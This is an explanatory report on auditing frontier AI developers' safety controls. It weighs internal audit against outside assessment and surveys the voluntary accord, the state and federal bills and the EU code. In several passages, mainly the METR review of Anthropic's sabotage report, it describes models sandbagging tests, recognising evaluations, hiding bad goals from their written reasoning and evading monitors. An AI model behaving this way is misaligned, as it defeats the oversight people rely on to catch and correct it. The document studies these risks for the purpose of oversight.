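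Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft the highest score, 50 per cent, because its framework said that it was subject to the company's governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". They could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks and controls or only check that staff had followed procedure. The score applies to an earlier version of the framework, not to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promised independent internal audits of compliance with its policy. Anthropic described internal compliance reviews and independent validation of its risk assessments, but did not specify an internal audit function.

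The reviewers scored published commitments, which may differ from practice in either direction, so a company that scored zero may still have internal auditors. Meta scored zero in both assessments, even though its filings point to an internal audit team. A listed developer could have experienced auditors who examine its accounts and data centres without having said publicly whether they also examine its most dangerous models.

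### Whether employees can be independent enough

An internal auditor is paid by the company and may own its shares. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see an in-house team as "marking one's own homework", and they cite surveys in which people trusted external assurance more. If internal audit is supposed to reassure the public, this is a serious objection even when the auditors report directly to the board.

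Supporters of internal audit usually argue that it works for the board. Directors need someone who is independent of the executives, has wide access and stays long enough to see whether problems return. An employee can meet those requirements if the board controls the appointment and protects the auditor from retaliation. To guard against poor work, Schuett recommends that outsiders review the audit team every two or three years and that the board receive the results.

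This reply holds only if the board wants to know the answer and will act on it. Stelling and colleagues found documented oversight of risk by a board committee at only three of the 12 developers. Anthropic was one of the three, but it scored just 25 per cent because it had no designated risk committee. A board with little time, or strong loyalty to a founder, could fail to act on an accurate report about the research cluster.

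The public would probably never learn what internal auditors found, because the chief audit executive needs permission to share reports outside the company. Until the company shares those findings, customers and regulators have to take its word that the auditors looked at the research cluster and that the board acted on what they found. Schuett opposes relying on developers to set up an internal audit function voluntarily, and thinks regulation may eventually have to require one.

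## The case for independent outside assessment

Brundage and colleagues want qualified outsiders to examine the confidential evidence about a developer's controls and report what they find, so that customers, insurers and the public don't have to take the developer's word. Fortune (2026) sums up the idea as not letting AI companies grade their own homework. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), to promote the idea.

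Supporters of outside assessment would not consider an internal audit function sufficient. Brundage and colleagues accept that internal auditors have some independence from product teams, but do not think this alone gives outsiders credible assurance.

### Why published information falls short

An outsider could test a developer's public product for years without learning that the research cluster exists. Brundage and colleagues expect this problem to grow. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house, or give a few chosen customers a version with fewer guardrails. They may also publish less about their safeguards to avoid helping attackers. As products come to combine several models, the final answer reveals less about how the system produced it. A sufficiently capable model might also deliberately do badly in a test, which is hard to spot from its answers alone.

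The people who do have the information may be too lenient, because safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. Even without that pressure, members of a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as evidence that outsiders help. Those tests found problems that insiders had missed and that developers fixed before release. They don't show that commercial pressure was the reason insiders missed them, and employees new to the work might have found some of the same problems.

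An outside auditor who works with several developers can compare them, which no insider can do. There is also a commercial argument for outside audits. If buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careless one can make the same safety claims at lower cost. Credible audits would let the careful developer prove its claims and give insurers a basis for setting prices. But this works best if nearly every developer takes part. Otherwise, the careful companies pay for audits while the riskiest ones avoid them.

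### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Each AI Assurance Level (AAL) includes the access granted at the level below and adds more. The paper's cost estimates are rough, and its dates for the top two levels assume significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Estimated to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
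| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor studies one system, mostly by sending it requests through the same kind of interface that customers use. The auditor can also try several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and turn the safety filters on and off. The company provides an organisation chart and written statements about how it trained the model, and lets the auditor interview key staff. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities and a limited red-team exercise. A typical conclusion would be that three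 weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor should notice dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring contradictions between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor would probably miss abilities that only a skilled tester could draw out, and any system that nobody mentioned. For example, an auditor who asked about the agent monitor would hear about the main platform and have little reason to look further.

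An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, using the company's documents as a guide. The auditor needs partial access to the system's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents and release decisions, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, attacks the safeguards at length, looks for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, and checks that the model under examination is the one customers receive. The auditor might then conclude that the company's capability results are reproducible and that it followed its release procedure for this model. Such an audit can expose sloppiness, selective reporting of good results, and departures from policy. For the monitor, it could well uncover the ten days when an engineer raised the alert threshold. But the auditor assumes that the sampled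 areas resemble the rest and that nobody is lying, so problems in an unsampled area, such as the research cluster, could remain hidden.

AAL-3 puts the whole company in scope. The auditor can examine any system or decision, inspect the models' weights and training data, and read internal messages about safety and security as staff write them. A lead auditor stays for several years, brings in specialists, reviews major decisions as the company makes them, and uses software to detect changes that might invalidate an earlier finding. The auditor also accounts for how the company has used its computing power, which can show that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. This is the first level at which an auditor could expect to find the research cluster without being told about it, because its chips would have to appear in the accounts. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment,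 but could still be fooled by someone who had tampered with the monitoring software or the hardware, or by several parties working together.

AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to check whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety. Several audit teams, chosen separately, would inspect sites at short notice, dismantle sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could then confirm, even allowing for attempts at evasion, that a company had kept to limits on dangerous training. They could still miss evasion techniques that nobody had thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

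Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that some other professions would not call AAL-1 work an audit. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

They first published these estimates in January 2026 and have since revised the paper. The date for AAL-2 has passed, and as of early October 2026 no company or auditor appears to have announced a completed audit at that level, though one could have taken place in private. The nearest public example may be METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. The participating companies had no right to approve the publication. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but it had not designed the pilot to provide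 robust accountability. The early-2027 date for AAL-3 can only refer to when such work might start, since it would take several years.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. In the report METR reviewed, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its safety policy did not yet require such a report, but the company wrote one as practice for a more capable model that would require it.

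METR received a draft on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October. It saw the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 fell below its next autonomy threshold. METR therefore had more than the checklist answers Gomez and colleagues emphasise in their account of the review.

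Even so, much of the evidence consisted of statements by the company. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability in tests. To check the answers, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistency. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training from one model to the next. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own collection of agent behaviour, but decided the behaviour was too unlike what the monitors were designed to detect.

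The most valuable result came from a follow-up question. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relied on this text to reveal signs of bad intent. If a model's training penalises it for what it writes there, it may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Anthropic first told METR that its training had applied negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report and admitted to "internal miscommunications" that had become clear only because of METR's questions.

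This is good evidence for outside assessment, because it weakens the argument that developers know their own systems best. Anthropic's staff had all the relevant records, and its stress-testing team was reviewing the same draft, but the mistake was discovered only after an outsider asked a question. However, this is a single case, and Anthropic's employees had to find the correct answer themselves. If the company had repeated its first answer, METR would have had little evidence to contradict it. The reviewers acknowledged that they had to assume good faith on many points, and that their methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

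METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, but thought none of them would change that conclusion. METR thought that Opus 4 could pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing anything about it in its reasoning. It also thought the model might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic allowed for, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. The third significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the data used to train later models. One of the minor issues concerned trials in which Anthropic's auditing methods had caught planted misbehaviour. METR pointed out that this misbehaviour was so broad and easy to trigger that catching it was only weak evidence that the methods would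 catch subtler kinds.

An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) replied that they largely agreed with both the internal and the outside review, though they did not endorse every concern and thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements. They had substantially revised their account of how sabotage might happen and changed how they train models so that a model's written reasoning would more faithfully reflect what the model is doing.

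METR also reviewed what Anthropic had cut from the public version. It found the redactions reasonable and persuaded Anthropic to publish a summary of one set of facts that mattered to the argument. A confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to read METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. Anthropic has continued to submit its reports for review, and METR (2026) examined the section on automated research and development in its February 2026 risk report.

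### Checking a company against its own framework

The sabotage review tested an argument about risk. Outside reviewers could also check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, as Aidan Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Schuett assigns this task to internal auditors. If a company had promised in its framework to monitor every internal agent, the reviewer would ask which runs the monitor had covered and who had approved any exceptions.

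Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and to give people inside and outside a company some assurance that it does. They acknowledge that reviews cost money and could leak sensitive information or damage a company's reputation, but think practices from other industries could reduce these problems. They offer options ranging from minimal to comprehensive on matters such as who does the review, what the reviewer sees and how much the company publishes, so a developer could start small.

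A compliance review has the practical advantage that its criteria already exist. Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI, and without criteria an auditor can offer only an opinion. The drawback is that the company wrote the criteria itself. A vague framework is easy to follow, and a developer that weakened its commitments, as Stelling and colleagues found some had, could pass this year's review because it promised less than it did last year.

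A review still has some value when a company's promise is too vague to check, because the reviewer can report that it is too vague. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare the company's practice with regulations and with what the rest of the industry does, so that the company could not lower the standard it is judged by simply by rewriting its policy.

### Scarce assessors, leaks and false comfort

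There may not be enough people to do the work. An audit team needs to understand AI testing, security and corporate governance, and for some risks it needs specialists such as biologists. Many of the people who know frontier AI well own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let others with a conflict of interest do narrow technical tasks if they disclosed it. They also suggest pairing large professional firms with small AI specialists, setting up an accreditation programme, and training academics to work on audits part-time.

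These are sensible ideas, but most of them will take years, and it is not yet clear who would provide most of the audits. AVERI does not plan to, though it hopes to run some pilot audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that is not exactly trying to be the auditor. Legal risk could further reduce the supply of audits. An auditor whose honest report lowers a developer's share price might face a lawsuit far larger than its fee, so it may turn away the riskiest clients, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. If lawmakers made that protection too broad, neither the developer nor the auditor might be liable for some harms.

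The scarcity of good auditors also weakens the argument for making audits compulsory soon. If a law required more audits than good auditors could carry out, bad auditors would do the rest. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and want regular public estimates of how many audits the field can carry out at a given quality.

Developers' worry about leaks has no complete answer either. The records that would convince an outsider are often the ones a thief or a rival would most like to see, a problem familiar from arms control. METR's sabotage review relied on ordinary precautions. Anthropic at first shared its draft with only a small team at METR under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor at AAL-3 would see far more, including the models' weights. Engineers are developing ways for an auditor to test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, and Anthropic and AISI have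 tried one of them, but only on small systems not in commercial use. For some years, then, deep access will depend mainly on vetting people, restricting their devices and dividing the most sensitive material among them.

The objection that audits give false comfort is harder to answer. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors and still collapsed in accounting scandals. A developer could advertise an AAL-1 audit of its flagship model, and most of its customers would not know that AAL-1 is the lowest level or that the audit covered only one system. The audit could then leave people worse informed than having no audit, because they would stop asking questions.

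Brundage and colleagues respond that every audit report should state its assurance level, its scope and anything the company refused to show. They also want certificates to lapse when the company makes a material change to the system. These measures would help a careful reader, but the headline conclusion can still be repeated without the caveats. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also found that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis, and that Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An assessor deciding whether to approve a release would not have had that evidence, and a reader who saw only the conclusion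 would not know how much METR's confidence depended on it.

### Private auditors or government inspectors

Brundage and colleagues prefer publicly supervised private auditors to government inspectors. They argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and cannot adapt as fast as the technology changes. They also worry about giving the main responsibility for auditing AI to governments, which already regulate it and want to use it for national security.

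Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body for AI modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after Enron to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The body would write standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw the accreditation of those who did it badly. The government would have the final say on its standards, but the body could pay its staff more than the civil service does. Several governments would appoint its board, and many of the seats would go to people from outside both AI and auditing, to keep the body from serving one government or the industry.

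There is also a good case for using government inspectors. The record of AISI and CAISI, both government bodies, suggests that governments can recruit at least some capable testers. A public inspector does not depend on the developer for fees or future contracts. Brundage and colleagues mention American regulators' monitoring inside the largest banks and nuclear power plants as a model for auditors who would work permanently at an AI company. Government inspectors do that monitoring. However, reactors change much more slowly than AI models, and public bodies also make mistakes, as when AISI lost control of test agents earlier in 2026.

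The difference between government and private assessors may matter less while assessment remains voluntary. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, only a few developers took part and assessors depended on the companies' goodwill for access. A government tester without a legal right of access is in much the same position as METR, but governments, unlike private firms, can create that right by law. Even Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits would probably need government involvement for legitimacy and enforcement.

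### Where the three positions part

None of the three camps wants to abolish the others' work. What they disagree about is whose judgement other people should rely on.

Much of that depends on whether staff rate their own controls accurately. An outsider will struggle to match the knowledge and speed of staff who do, but may be more reliable than staff who don't, even while knowing less. How well a sample represents the whole company matters most to the outsider, who sees a small part of it for a short time and has to assume that the rest is similar. Proving that an assessment covers every system is a problem for everyone, because an engineer, an internal auditor and a visiting assessor can all work from the same incomplete list.

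Schuett wants an auditor independent enough for the directors to trust, while Brundage and colleagues want one who can also reassure the public. But an outsider whom the developer selects and pays has a conflict of interest too. Insiders and outsiders also differ in their power to get problems fixed. Managers can order a fix, and internal auditors can press for one through the board. An outside assessor can recommend that the company put a monitor on the research cluster, but the company can ignore the recommendation unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists on it.

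## What laws and voluntary commitments require

A developer will find it harder to ignore an outside assessor's recommendation if it has promised to act on it, or if the law requires it to. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Donald Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits their companies to both internal and external checks on their controls. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.)

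### The four layers of the White House Accord

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording of all four layers. The first layer is a set of controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems. The second layer is an internal team that ensures the controls are "operating as intended" and any faults are fixed. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls operate as intended. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the staff who run the controls, the internal team and the external assessor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they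 find.

"Operating as intended" is a narrow test. A badly designed monitor could pass it, and an assessor who found every existing monitor working as intended might never mention the unmonitored research cluster. The wording would also allow the second layer to be a risk team inside management, although such a team would not count as internal audit in the strict sense.

The Accord sets no timetable for the assessments and does not require anyone to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, though Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

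Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the Accord morally binding, but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that cancelled its outside audit would face no penalty under the Accord, and the public might not find out.

### Illinois: an audit every year from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first US law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

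The Senate's engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to a developer that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold could exclude a company whose model matches the best ones using less computation.

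Every large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with certain weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer would therefore have to explain how it manages risk from agents on a research cluster, but could decide how closely to monitor them.

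Once a year, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties. The report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and explain what information the auditor reviewed and how. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI has no agreed audit criteria yet. The bill also does not specify whether the auditor must provide limited or reasonable assurance. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met the requirement.

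The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, unredacted, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The bill does not expressly mention interviews with staff or direct access to systems. That could matter, since METR made its most valuable discovery in its review of Anthropic by asking a follow-up question.

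Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Both offices can request access to the report, but the bill allows redactions in that version too. If the developer removed the passage about the research cluster on security grounds, they might have to rely on the developer's description of what was missing.

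Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur them by skipping the audit or failing to follow its own framework. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers the share would be far smaller. The bill sets no deadline for fixing what the auditor finds. The Attorney General could use a published finding as evidence in a lawsuit, which would give developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

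### California and New York

California has started by regulating the assessors. Its governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and AB 1405 became law the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

California's SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, which would assess AI systems and models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to help identify safety standards, and will set requirements for the verifiers' expertise, methods and independence. The agency must certify verifiers by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website published before the governor signed the bill.

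California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that nobody outside the registry may offer or conduct an AI audit. The coalition is an advocacy group whose members testified on the California bills. The California State Assembly's *AB 1405*, an analysis of a 2025 version of the bill, gives a narrower definition, in which a "covered audit" is one that a state statute requires an independent third party to perform. If lawmakers kept that definition, the registry may have little effect on frontier AI at first, because California does not require frontier developers to commission such audits.

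Neither law requires a developer to hire an assessor, but both may make it easier to find a competent one. Illinois, by contrast, will require audits from 2028 but without a licensing system for auditors. Virginia, the third state the Transparency Coalition covers, has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. It does not require an outsider to check a company's claims before the company publishes them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that laws of this kind generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose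 how they manage them. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the New York law very similar in scope and substance to the Illinois law and to California's earlier transparency law, except that only Illinois requires an audit.

### The FRONTIER Act bill

A bill in Congress would give outside assessors much more power. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In October, Crowell & Moring reported that Congress was still considering it.

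As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers. A "large" frontier developer has earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework, on terms close to those in Illinois. However, the auditor would be entitled to access personnel and systems as well as documents, which would make it easier to check whether a monitor works in practice.

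The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. Such a developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. This assessor would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and repairs were good enough, including for internal use, so a developer could not pass simply by following a weak framework.

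Under the bill, risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is difficult to audit. An assessor might be able to establish how often a monitor fails, but would then have to weigh that against benefits such as faster medical research, and reasonable assessors could disagree on the result even if they agreed on the evidence.

At least every six months, the assessor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, describing any limits on its access. If the assessor reported on 1 March that the research cluster had no monitor, the developer would have until 15 March to explain in writing what it had done or intended to do. The assessor would then have seven days to judge whether that was adequate, and the developer would have to send the government its response, with the assessor's opinion, by 31 March.

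If new information undermined an earlier finding, the assessor would have to issue a supplementary report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether the developer had carried out a fix. A developer that failed to provide access or submit its response could face a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation. The bill sets no specific penalty for refusing a recommended fix, but the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory.

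An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, people could sue the assessor only for death or serious physical injury resulting from wilful misconduct. This limit would address the worry that liability will deter competent auditors, but a careless assessor would risk only its licence. It could lose that licence if a model it had approved proved unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

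The bill could also displace some state rules. The Foundation for American Innovation says the bill's framework would take precedence over new state laws on third-party auditing. If Congress passed the bill in that form before 2028, the Illinois audit might never begin.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

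Commitment 8 requires companies that sign the chapter to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. The person responsible for assurance might be a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent. That person tells the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. Assurance must be internal and, "as appropriate", external, so the commitment does not always require an outside audit.

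An appendix to the Code more firmly requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's risk assessment. It is also exempt if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption could be important because there is a shortage of assessors.

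These evaluators test models and may not check what the company's monitor covers. The company includes their reports in the model report it sends to the European Commission's AI Office, and updates the model report at least every six months for its most capable models. The public may see only a summary. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine providers that breach their legal duties up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

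### What the rules leave undecided

| Instrument | Who is bound | Who assesses what | How often | Who sees the result | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Internal team and outside assessor check whether controls operate as intended | Not stated | Board committee | Committee ensures repair; no penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Outside auditor checks compliance, including with the company's framework | Yearly | Public and state officials, with redactions | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
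| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed) | Verifiers and auditors | No compulsory assessment of frontier developers | Not applicable | Not applicable | No duty on developers to repair findings |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Developer assesses its own risks | Before releases, with a yearly framework review | Public and the state | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
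| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Lower revenue and spending tier | Outside auditor checks compliance with the company's framework | Yearly | Public and officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Higher revenue and spending tier | Licensed assessor judges whether safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | Government in full; public with redactions | Deadlines for a response; daily penalties; possible suspension |
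| EU Code of Practice (in use) | Companies that sign | Company provides assurance; outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | Around releases, with regular updates | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Fines for breaching the AI Act |

None of these laws or commitments specifies how many records an assessor must sample, or how many failures are too many. Illinois leaves both questions to auditing standards that barely exist for frontier AI, and the FRONTIER Act would leave them to later regulations.

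Illinois, the FRONTIER Act, the EU Code, the Accord and the RAISE Act do not require an assessor to use independent records to find every place where agents run. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act do include internal use, and the EU Code requires a company to consider a model's systemic risk as a whole. California has yet to set its standards.

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have the clearest rules on independence, though the developer still chooses and pays the assessor under both. Developers also choose and pay their evaluators under the EU Code. The Accord uses the word "independent" without defining it, California has left the details to a state agency, and the RAISE Act requires no outside assessor.

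The FRONTIER Act would impose the strictest requirements for fixing problems. Very large developers would have to respond to findings by a fixed date, and the assessor would judge the response. The Accord makes a board committee responsible for fixes but sets no deadline. Under the EU Code, a company must not proceed with a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, but the company itself judges whether it is. Illinois can punish a breach but sets no date for fixing it, while California and New York do not require developers to act on an outside assessor's findings.

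## Whether self-assessment overstates how well controls work

To find out whether people overrate their own controls, someone has to compare their ratings with a check of the same controls. Australia's federal agencies rate their own cyber security every year, and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which reports to Parliament, has repeatedly checked whether those ratings are accurate. Updating software at a government department is very different from monitoring AI agents, but in both cases the people who run a control judge how well it works and report to others who can't easily check.

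The Australian controls are ordinary security measures. Since 2013, agencies have had to let only approved programs run, install security updates for applications and operating systems, and restrict administrator accounts. The government later required four more measures. From late 2018, agencies rated themselves on a four-level scale ("ad hoc", "developing", "managing" and "embedded"), and the cyber rules required them to reach "managing".

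### What the auditors found

As part of its financial audits for 2020–21, ANAO reviewed how 18 agencies had rated themselves the year before. Its staff read policies, interviewed employees and tested some of the controls on each agency's finance and personnel systems. They did similar reviews in the next two years.

| Review | Agencies reviewed | Rated themselves at the required level | Had adequate evidence |
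|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| 2021–22 | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022–23 | 20 | 2 | 2 |

In the first review, four of the five agencies that claimed the required level could not justify the claim, either because they lacked the evidence the rules require or because ANAO's tests did not support the rating. ANAO did not say how many fell into each group, so some may have had working controls but poor records.

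Of the five agencies that claimed the required level, four (80 per cent) could not support the claim. The other 13 agencies did not claim that level, so 22 per cent of all 18 made an unsupported claim. A minister deciding how far to trust a good rating needs the 80 per cent figure, because it measures how often agencies that claimed a pass could not support it.

Many passing self-ratings can be false even when most teams rate themselves correctly. Suppose that 100 teams rate a control and only 10 meet the standard. Nine of those 10 rate themselves as passing, but so do nine of the 90 that fall short. Ninety teams have rated themselves correctly, yet half of the 18 passing ratings are false. If 60 teams had met the standard, the same error rate would have produced 54 true passes and only four false ones. A passing self-rating is therefore least reliable when few teams meet the standard.

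The later reviews were more favourable, but there were very few high ratings to check. ANAO accepted both high ratings in 2021–22 and both in 2022–23. Across the first two reviews, three of seven high ratings had adequate evidence. If those three had been distributed at random among the seven, there would still have been a one in seven chance that they included both of the 2021–22 ratings, so the improvement is weak evidence that agencies had become more accurate.

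ANAO's counts are also inconsistent. In 2021–22, it wrote that the number of agencies reporting the required level had not changed, but it counted two that year and five the year before. It found only two agencies that had lowered their ratings, which would have left three if the agencies were the same in both years. Perhaps some agencies became more careful after ANAO challenged their ratings, but the published figures cannot show that.

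In 2020–21, some agencies understated their compliance, reporting requirements as incomplete when ANAO thought they had met them. The agencies attributed this to different interpretations of what the requirements covered and were meant to achieve.

### Ratings of individual controls

Two other audits compared ratings control by control. In *Cyber Resilience* (2018), ANAO examined the Treasury, the National Archives and Geoscience Australia against the four original controls. Geoscience Australia had correctly reported that it did not comply, and it met none of the four. The Treasury had correctly claimed three, and it finished work on the fourth before ANAO completed its assessment. The National Archives had claimed all four but met only two. It did not properly restrict which programs could run or keep its operating systems up to date.

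In *Cyber Security Strategies of Non-Corporate Commonwealth Entities* (Report 32 of 2020–21), ANAO checked three agencies that had each claimed to have fully implemented at least one of the same controls. The Future Fund, which invests money for the government, was right about both of its claims. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet was wrong about its control on administrators' accounts, and the Attorney-General's Department was wrong about its control on operating-system updates. The Attorney-General's Department ran the self-assessment scheme and wrote guidance for it, so its mistake probably didn't come from unfamiliarity with the rules.

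Across these two audits, three of the six agencies were wrong about at least one control, and all three had overrated themselves. This is better evidence of overstatement than the first annual review, because ANAO found controls that fell short, not just missing records.

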